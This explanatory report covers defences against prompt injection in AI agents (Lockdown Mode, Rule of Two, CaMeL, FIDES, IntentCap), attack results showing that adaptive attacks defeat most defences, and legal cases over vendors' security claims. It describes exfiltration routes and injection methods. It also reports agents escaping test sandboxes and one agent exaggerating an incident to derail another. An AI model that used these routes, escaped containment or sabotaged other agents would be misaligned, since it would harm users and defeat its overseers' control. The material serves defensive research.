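OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026 for companies, schools and health care organizations, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), this optional setting "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to get private data out of ChatGPT. Ordinary code switches the features off, so no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. The details below come from OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

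| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Code in canvas | No network access |
| File downloads | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces |
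| Memory and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

A cached page is a copy that OpenAI already holds. When ChatGPT reads the copy, "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", so nothing appears in the website owner's logs. This closes the leak through web addresses that researchers had been finding in ChatGPT since 2023. Lockdown Mode removes most ways of communicating with the outside, which is one part of the lethal trifecta, but leaves the other two, private data and untrusted content, in place. OpenAI acknowledges that a hostile instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and spoil its answer.

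OpenAI has become more careful about what it promises for ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February explanation that the mode worked by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. By early June, OpenAI had changed "deterministically preventing" to "limiting". Its help page now adds that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", because risk may remain in connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and undiscovered techniques. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

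Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, liked the design because its protections don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker from getting data out. The inference is sound, since OpenAI would have little reason to offer the mode if the defaults gave the same protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the mode is meant for people at elevated risk, for whom the loss of function is worthwhile. That is a reason for most people to leave it off, but it doesn't contradict Willison, because being an unlikely target doesn't make an attack less likely to work.

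OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some of the riskier features that remain available in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, as a warning that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their dangers. One such feature is the setting that gives Codex access to the internet. The label doesn't restrict the feature, but according to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features "outside of the standard representations and warranties" it makes for its generally available services.

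### The Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode always removes the same part of the trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets developers choose which part to give up. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
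- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than its counterpart in Willison's trifecta, because it includes changes such as deleting a file, which leak nothing.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a person's inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders (giving up A), run it in a test environment without real data (giving up B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent may also change which properties it has partway through a session. It could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

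The guarantee is that an injection in a stranger's text can't both reach private data and have an outside effect. It depends on the developer classifying every input and tool correctly, and on nothing hostile persisting into the next session. ChatGPT's memory feature showed how a stranger's instructions could persist between sessions.

The guarantee is also weaker than "cannot" when a person's approval takes the place of C. Meta's example travel assistant may handle both web pages and private data if, among other controls, a human confirms each booking or payment. Meta acknowledges that this can fail if the user confirms blindly. It publishes no measurements of how many tasks an agent can still complete under the rule, and concedes that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, will be hard to fit into it.

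### Checking every action

Many useful tasks need all three properties at some point. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the tools but check each use with a reference monitor, a computer security idea from 1972. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how one works. When the agent requests a tool call, the monitor pauses it and computes the state that would result. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the change and notifies the agent that it has blocked the call. Otherwise, the call goes ahead. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor stops a forbidden email before it is sent.

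A monitor that sees only "send this file to this address" can check whether the assistant may send files, but not whether the user or a stranger chose the address. Checking access rights doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. Three published designs, CaMeL, FIDES and IntentCap, address this by recording where each piece of information came from.

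### CaMeL: a plan that strangers can't edit

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of seeing "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send a colleague the document he requested at their last meeting. The colleague's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. Going by the descriptions in TechSpot and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the system handles such a request as follows:

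1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program. The program says to open the notes, find the address and the document's name in them, fetch the document and send it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and fills in the two values. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it do anything except return wrong values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches to every value a record of where the value came from and who may have access to it.
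4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. If the address came from an untrusted source, it can refuse to send the document or ask the user.

Fixing the plan in step 1 is not enough on its own. If somebody replaces the colleague's address in the notes with their own, the plan is still "send the document to the address in the notes", and the assistant would carry it out and send the document to the wrong person. Only the check in step 4 can catch this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies turned off, and in one category of attack 138 of 141 attempts succeeded against an agent based on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

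CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text can't determine the agent's actions and that values go only where the policies allow, provided that the policies are right and the user's request is genuine. Tallam and Miller point out that people can be tricked into submitting a hostile prompt. Varonis' Reprompt attack worked similarly, because Copilot treated a question from a link as if the user had typed it. CaMeL would presumably build its plan from that question.

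#### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 36 attacker goals. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 77%. Tallam and Miller give 67%, but their citation for it leads to an unrelated paper. An unprotected agent based on GPT-4o averaged 84% in Microsoft's tests on the same suite. CaMeL may have used a different model, so the gap between 77% and 84% only roughly indicates how much its protection lowers the completion rate.

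Enforcing limits in software reduces task completion much more when the model is weaker. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks. An agent that only marked outside text as untrusted completed 60%, though it was far less secure. CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program without seeing the data, which small models often fail to do.

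CaMeL also needs more computation. *CapLite* (2026), which tested 15 models, measured 93,700 tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) per episode with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence. Attackers succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts against CaMeL, or about one in 700. In *ToolFence* (2026), tasks took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it. Both papers propose competing defences, so their comparisons may be biased against CaMeL, but it clearly needs more computation because it calls a model repeatedly to write and run its programs.

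### FIDES: labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data two labels. One marks whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

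Two rules then govern tool calls:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- Data may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read it.

In an ordinary agent these rules would soon stop all work. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does everything it decides afterwards. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the context. Suppose that a user wants the agent to read three recent emails and, if one of them proposes a meeting, add it to the calendar:

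1. FIDES fetches the emails, stores them in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model has an isolated model look in the variable for a meeting request. The isolated model has no tools and may answer only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the isolated model copies the date, time and participants into a second variable.
4. The planning model puts that variable into the calendar request without reading what it contains.

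A stranger can still influence the answer in step 2, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The policy has to allow this small influence, or the agent couldn't do the task. A stranger might get a false meeting added to the calendar but could not use the email to make the agent forward other mail.

The researchers did not restrict answers in this way when they tested FIDES, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't require it. They compared an unprotected agent, the same agent with policy checks, and FIDES with those checks, all using GPT-4o. The percentages are for tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

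| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Policy checks added | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The attack counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored incorrectly, such as attacks it marked as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool.

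Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent (the last two rows). But it completed about 34 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent, a drop of two fifths, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest loss in utility" in the paper's conclusion. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables it could not read.

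No model will recover all of the lost tasks, because FIDES is supposed to refuse some of them. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what a defence against injected instructions has to prevent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 41 defences and found that most could not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task.

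FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but Invariant Labs' tool poisoning attack showed that they may not be. And it assumes that data is labelled correctly. In the test, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks would come from.

### IntentCap: permissions for one task

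CaMeL and FIDES follow data through a task. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose IntentCap, which decides which sources may fill in each part of a request. In their example, a user wants the tables from two PDF files saved as spreadsheets, and one issue (a public note) posted to a particular project on GitHub. Text from the PDFs should affect the spreadsheets and perhaps the wording of the issue, but not which project the issue goes to.

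IntentCap assigns each part of the request to one of four sources:

- The user supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- A skill or other set of instructions supplies the procedure.
- The tool's schema states which inputs the tool accepts.
- Files and tool results supply values, such as the contents of a table.

A language model then proposes a "lease", a short-lived permission for one action. The lease would allow one issue in the named project and expire after use. It must point to the place in the user's request where the project's name appears. A checker with fixed rules allows the action only if the name is there and the lease grants nothing beyond what the user authorized. If hidden text in a PDF names another project, the checker blocks the action because that name isn't in the user's request.

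The checker would also stop an accidental error, such as an agent mistaking a table heading for the project's name because a skill ran the text of a PDF together. It can still work if an attacker has taken over the model that proposes leases, because that model doesn't make the decision. But IntentCap depends on the trustworthiness of the software that records the user's choices, labels the sources and enforces the result.

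Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test sets, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. It passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on harmless actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 forbidden events (94%), so nearly all of the protection comes from keeping the sources separate.

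A replay can show whether the rules classify recorded events correctly, but not whether a working agent could finish its tasks under them. The paper gives no completion rate to compare with an unprotected agent's, and Zheng and colleagues leave delays and attacks on the labels for future work. Some loss of function seems likely. For example, when a user pastes in a document, the prototype can't reliably tell who wrote it, so it doesn't allow the document's text to determine a destination.

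### Channels that nobody listed

Software can block only the routes that its developers thought of or that pass through its checks. ChatGPT's sandbox leaked data through domain name lookups because OpenAI had not treated them as a way of sending data. According to Loupia's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* (2026), Lockdown Mode had a similar gap in the preview of web code until OpenAI fixed it in September 2026.

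Defenders of enforcement can reply that these were bugs in ordinary code, which OpenAI could fix for everyone, while nobody can fix a model's gullibility that way. This is a good reply for an assistant with a few tools behind one checkpoint, but a weaker one for a browser, which can contact outside systems in many ways, or for an agent that types commands into a computer. *Tether* (2026) notes that existing monitors assume structured requests with a known meaning, but the effects of a typed command may be unclear until it runs. Tether runs the command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It applies the changes only if the policy permits everything the agent has done so far.

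Data can also escape through the pattern of permitted actions. Someone who sees which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may be able to infer what it has read. Radware's ZombieAgent attack carried data in the choice and order of web addresses. Tallam and Miller say CaMeL could also leak data through error messages, the number of repeated requests and the time a task takes.

FIDES enforces "explicit secrecy", which covers data the agent sends directly. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks through what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover those leaks too, but it would in effect prevent the agent from doing anything outsiders can see once it has read something confidential, and few people would want such an assistant. Costa and colleagues consider explicit secrecy a reasonable compromise, which web browsers have also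 adopted, because an observer can infer only limited information. That is probably right for most documents, but a six-digit login code is short enough to leak this way.

### Harm through permitted actions

A monitor stops only what its rules forbid, so an agent can still do damage without breaking any of them. In Kanchi's experiment, an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which made another agent miss its deadline. Iyer and Babu concede that their method of withholding risky tools has a similar gap, since an agent can still misuse a tool the user has unlocked.

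FIDES has the same gap. If a user asks for a summary of recent mail and one email contains an instruction to make the summary empty, the isolated model might obey, and FIDES would deliver the empty summary to the right person. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could also require the contents of a message to be trusted. The agent could then no longer send summaries of mail from outside.

*The LLMbda Calculus* suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach. In one successful attack on CaMeL, a document directed a payment. CaMeL's designers regard such cases as outside what their system defends against. If a user says "pay this bill", the bill has to supply the amount and the account, and the software cannot tell that the bill is false. The paper found the same few remaining cases in four independently built systems and attributes them to the "semantic limit" of tracking where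 data came from.

One answer is to add a check on whether the request makes sense. *ConfGuard*, which is for agents that maintain industrial machines, compares each value with a physical model of the machine and rejects implausible values, whatever their source. Its designers say it could run alongside a check on origins, since the two reject different requests. But it relies on the known physical laws that machines obey. Nobody has an equivalent model of a fair summary or a reasonable invoice, so a person or another language model has to judge those, and we can again say only what the system will probably do.

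Enforcing limits in software still reduces the damage an agent can do. An agent that can email only the user's manager may send a misleading summary, but it can't send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

### Rules that are wrong or too much work

All of these designs depend on someone writing the right rules. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for such rules and a monitor with a mathematically verified core, but acknowledges that even this monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody put in the policy. If a rule requires addresses to come from the company directory and an attacker has changed the directory, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and approve the wrong address.

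Writing the rules is also a lot of work, because CaMeL needs a policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect that a company with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend shared rules in a simpler language, and three levels of strictness. Reading harmless data would need only a basic check, moving the user's own files might need a confirmation, and sending mail or money would need the full check and more than one form of approval. This would reduce the number of prompts, but the riskiest actions would again depend on people reading what they approve.

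Some defences let a model write the rules for each task. *CapLite* compared several of these and concluded that their agents complete more tasks but also let more attacks through. SkillScope's generated conditions removed most violations in skills, but they were written instructions that the agent sometimes overlooked. IntentCap lets a model propose permissions, but fixed rules decide whether to grant them. This looks promising, though nobody has yet published a test of it with a live agent under attack.

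*ToolFence* reduces the delay in a similar way. Requests that match a plan prepared in advance go straight through, and a model reviews only the rest. A task took 10.3 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for an unprotected agent.

A broad rule is easier to get right than a detailed one. Someone with a personal ChatGPT account can turn on Lockdown Mode without writing any policy, but loses Agent Mode, Deep Research and live web pages. Companies that want to keep some of their connected apps need more detailed rules. OpenAI advises company administrators to avoid letting an app change anything unless they can confirm that a malicious outsider would not see the effect. To follow this advice, an administrator would have to know who can see the result of every action in every app.

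## How can outsiders check a scope claim, and who answers if it is false?

A software limit helps customers only if they can find out that it exists and what it covers. So far, outsiders have mostly had to work this out for themselves. Willison discovered ChatGPT's package server by experimenting, and Varonis learned of a hidden Copilot setting by questioning Copilot. A vendor could make this easier by wording its claims so that outsiders can test them.

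### What a checkable claim contains

Makers of security products have written such claims for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying these products, the maker writes a document called a security target. It identifies the exact version of the product, the threats the product resists, the conditions it assumes and the functions that provide the protection. A laboratory tests the product against this document, and the certificate covers only the version tested.

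OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, gives similar guidance for AI agents and also uses the example of a mail summarizer that can send mail. It suggests three remedies: an extension that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user reviews and sends every draft. A vendor could say "it does not send mail by itself" after adopting any of these, but the remedies fail in different ways, so a customer needs to know which one the vendor chose.

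Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to "limit tools available to each agent" and to enforce the limit with authentication and authorization. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long recommended least privilege. In its AI risk framework, it also asks organizations to document their test sets and measurements, and to say how far the results apply beyond the test conditions.

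Together, this guidance suggests five things a vendor should state. The last column gives a case where the detail was missing or wrong.

| Element | What the vendor should state | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and destinations | What the assistant can do and where data can go | OpenAI blocked direct connections from ChatGPT's sandbox but not name lookups |
| Attacker | What an attacker can control, such as an email, a web page or a browser extension | Claude for Chrome accepted clicks that no person had made |
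| Place of enforcement | Whether the limit depends on instructions, training, a classifier or ordinary code | Atlas users learned that ChatGPT "is trained to ask" but not how often it fails to |
| Version | The product, plan, settings and date | ChatGPT ran Python with or without internet access, depending on the feature |
| Test | A procedure that others can repeat, and the result to expect | Anthropic gave success rates for its 2026 browser test but not the number of attempts |

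The version of a hosted assistant is harder to identify than that of a program on the customer's own computer, because the vendor can change the assistant overnight and nobody outside the company can go back and test the old one. A dated claim therefore needs an accompanying public record of changes.

### One vendor sentence, rewritten

In 2023 OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's code interpreter had "strict network controls to prevent external internet access". This describes a result but gives an outsider little to test. A checkable version might read as follows, with details invented for the example:

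> As of March 1, on all plans, code in the ChatGPT sandbox can contact only one other system, our package server. It can download packages from that server but cannot store anything there. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks all other traffic, including domain name lookups. These limits hold even if an attacker writes all the code in the sandbox. They do not cover ChatGPT's other tools or code that runs in your browser. The attached program tries each type of connection and lists those that succeed, which should be only package downloads.

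Of Check Point's two discoveries, the name lookups would have contradicted the third sentence of this text, and the shared notes on the package server would have contradicted the second, so nobody would have had to argue about whether "internet access" includes indirect access.

The attached program could confirm that one way of storing data on the package server fails, but it could not rule out others. For that, OpenAI would have to let an independent auditor inspect the server. The full claim is also too long for most users, though a vendor could publish a short summary that links to it.

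Security engineers usually assume that an attacker already knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone leaks the secret or works it out. This answers a vendor who might object that so much detail helps attackers.

When ordinary code enforces a limit, outsiders can support a broad claim about it by reading the rule and running a few well-chosen tests. For a claim that depends on a model, such as "it asks before it sends", they also need to measure the failure rate through testing.

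### What no failures in 100 trials means

Suppose a vendor gives an assistant 100 independent tasks and it never sends mail without asking. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is

(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

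An assistant that fails in 3% of tasks would still complete a 100-task test without a failure about one time in 20. If an assistant completes n tasks without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 tasks, the vendor would therefore need about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even one failure in 10,000 would mean 100 a day for a service that handles a million tasks daily.

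A zero result from a small test is compatible with a much higher true rate than one from a large test. Anthropic's 2025 test of browser-specific attacks may have included as few as 14 attempts. If so, the true rate could be as high as 19% despite the 0% result. In Kanchi's main experiment, agents never interfered when the option was unlisted, but with 52 episodes per condition, the true rate in each could still be as high as 5.6%. Kanchi therefore treats a zero as setting an upper bound on the rate, not as proof that the rate is zero.

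Kanchi's four such conditions used the same 52 starting situations, so the 208 episodes for each model do not count as the independent trials the formula requires. The models also ran at a setting that removes nearly all random variation, so repeating a situation would have produced nearly the same result. Similarly, a vendor that runs ten tasks 100 times each may have evidence closer to ten trials than to 1,000.

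An agent can also score zero by doing nothing. GLM-5, one of the models Kanchi tested, returned no text in 28% to 35% of its calls in some of these conditions, and Kanchi notes that this partly explains its zeros. A vendor should therefore report how many tasks the assistant completed as well as how often it broke the limit.

This arithmetic assumes that future tasks resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for everyday mistakes if the vendor draws its test tasks from real use. The assumption fails for attacks, because an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it.

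### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell assistants themselves.

Those reports mostly relied on fixed lists of known attacks or on general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead tried an attack, scored the result, revised the attack and tried again. They did this with several kinds of software and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks' success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

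Two defences are Spotlighting, which marks text to show the model what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks. Attacks got past three of the four classifiers tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all.

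These numbers do not predict how often an ordinary user's assistant will be hijacked. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacking program could see the classifier's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether somebody could break each defence, not how hard that would be. They acknowledge that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences uses ordinary code to track where data came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

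Still, it is realistic to assume a patient attacker when a product is public. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never see how it responded, but can practise first on the same assistant through their own account. Radware revised its email in much this way until Deep Research followed the instructions in it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". However, a single attack that others can reproduce is enough to disprove a claim such as "it never sends data to strangers".

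### Thousands of copies of one attack

Vendors can respond by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection gives better protection, using two published programs that generate attacks, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

Both programs attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three types of attack that neither had been trained on. The worst of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set in 27.5%.

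He and his colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by applying it to new tasks than by looking for another. Both programs include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

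To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, then used the descriptions to build a catalogue of strategies for each attack system. A language model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each catalogue explained a separate family of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, which rewards successful attacks that use a new strategy, reached about 0.6. PIPETTE's reward used the same kind of score, so the comparison may favor it.

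The evidence that a larger collection can make a model *less* safe is weak. The test had only 40 tasks, so the main gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other comparisons, but by only one or two tasks, and in the third it did better by one. The evidence of repetition is stronger, and it is enough to undermine claims based on a collection's size, because a vendor that has tested its assistant against 7,000 successful attacks may have tested it against only a handful of strategies.

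An average success rate can hide the same problem. If a test covers ten techniques equally and an assistant always resists nine of them but always fails against the tenth, the attack success rate is 10%, yet an attacker who knows about the tenth will succeed every time. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used that technique but evidently didn't exploit it fully.

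*AutoPI* recommends that testers report which techniques they covered along with the success rate. A vendor that now says its assistant "is trained to ask" could then report how often the assistant acted without asking, which techniques the attacker used, and how many attempts the attacker had.

### Who answers for a false claim

Testing may show that a claim is false, but it doesn't make the vendor correct the claim or compensate anyone. Courts and regulators can do both, although few of the best-known cases so far have depended on a scope claim.

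#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

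Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

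The dispute was over what the chatbot said about fares, not what Air Canada had said about the chatbot, so it didn't involve a scope claim. But assistants also make statements about their own limits, such as ChatGPT's false assurance in Check Point's demonstration. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company could be responsible for such statements too if a customer reasonably relied on them and lost money.

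The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and anyone could compare it with the written policy. A person whose assistant has leaked a document may have no record of the leak, let alone proof of the harm it caused.

#### US rules on deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC considers the overall impression and does not have to show that the company meant to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

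These rules could therefore apply to a scope claim that is literally true but misleading. "Limited to making GET requests" was an accurate description of ChatGPT's browser in 2023, but a regulator could ask whether ordinary users took it to mean that browsing could not send out their data.

The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against Zoom, a video service. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only a meeting's participants read its contents, but the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access. Like many scope claims, this one was about who could see private data. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations and said it had already addressed the problems. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which also settled. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing on general text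 had found 53% accuracy. Workado's claim was about an ability rather than a limit, but the case shows that a claim is much easier to challenge when it includes a number.

An assistant's vendor would have several defences. A warning next to a claim makes the claim harder to call deceptive, and OpenAI qualified its GET rule in the same post. A warning on a separate help page would count for less. The FTC also judges a claim by how its intended audience would understand it, so a vendor could argue that a post for developers assumed technical knowledge. Individuals can't sue under the federal law, but many states have similar laws that let them.

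#### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's advertising can affect its legal duties. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, which brings much stricter duties.

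Suppose a company sells an assistant for answering questions about office software, but its advertisements also recommend it for ranking job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, so the company would face the stricter duties even if its manual mentions only office software. If a customer, rather than the company, decides to use the assistant for ranking applicants, the customer can take on the provider's duties.

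However, the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends, not by what the assistant can do. Programming does not become an intended purpose of a company bot just because the bot writes Python when asked. A provider can also argue that it is not responsible for every use somebody might invent, but the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. After the publicity about shopping and restaurant bots, a provider would have trouble calling off-topic use unforeseeable. Still, a false scope claim does not automatically violate the Act, and the definition may have little practical effect for an assistant that is not high-risk.

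#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

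The scope claim at issue in this case is about OpenAI's laboratory, not what ChatGPT does for its users. The complaint says that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but removes or omits them in experiments. The state could also win without proving that any statement was false, because a public nuisance claim depends on the danger, not on what the company said about it.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations for a statement that millions of people may have read.

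OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint alleges that OpenAI instead obstructed the investigation. OpenAI can reasonably cite its disclosures since July in arguing how severe a remedy should be, but they don't show whether the earlier assurances were accurate, and no court has yet ruled on that.

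#### The planned EU investigations

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg.

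The Commission has been asking advanced AI providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (The Next Web, 2026). The California case raises the same factual question, but the legal duty is different because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The companies' advertising does not seem to be at issue under the Act.

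The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both sets of incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers say this puts them outside the Commission's authority. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews also asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

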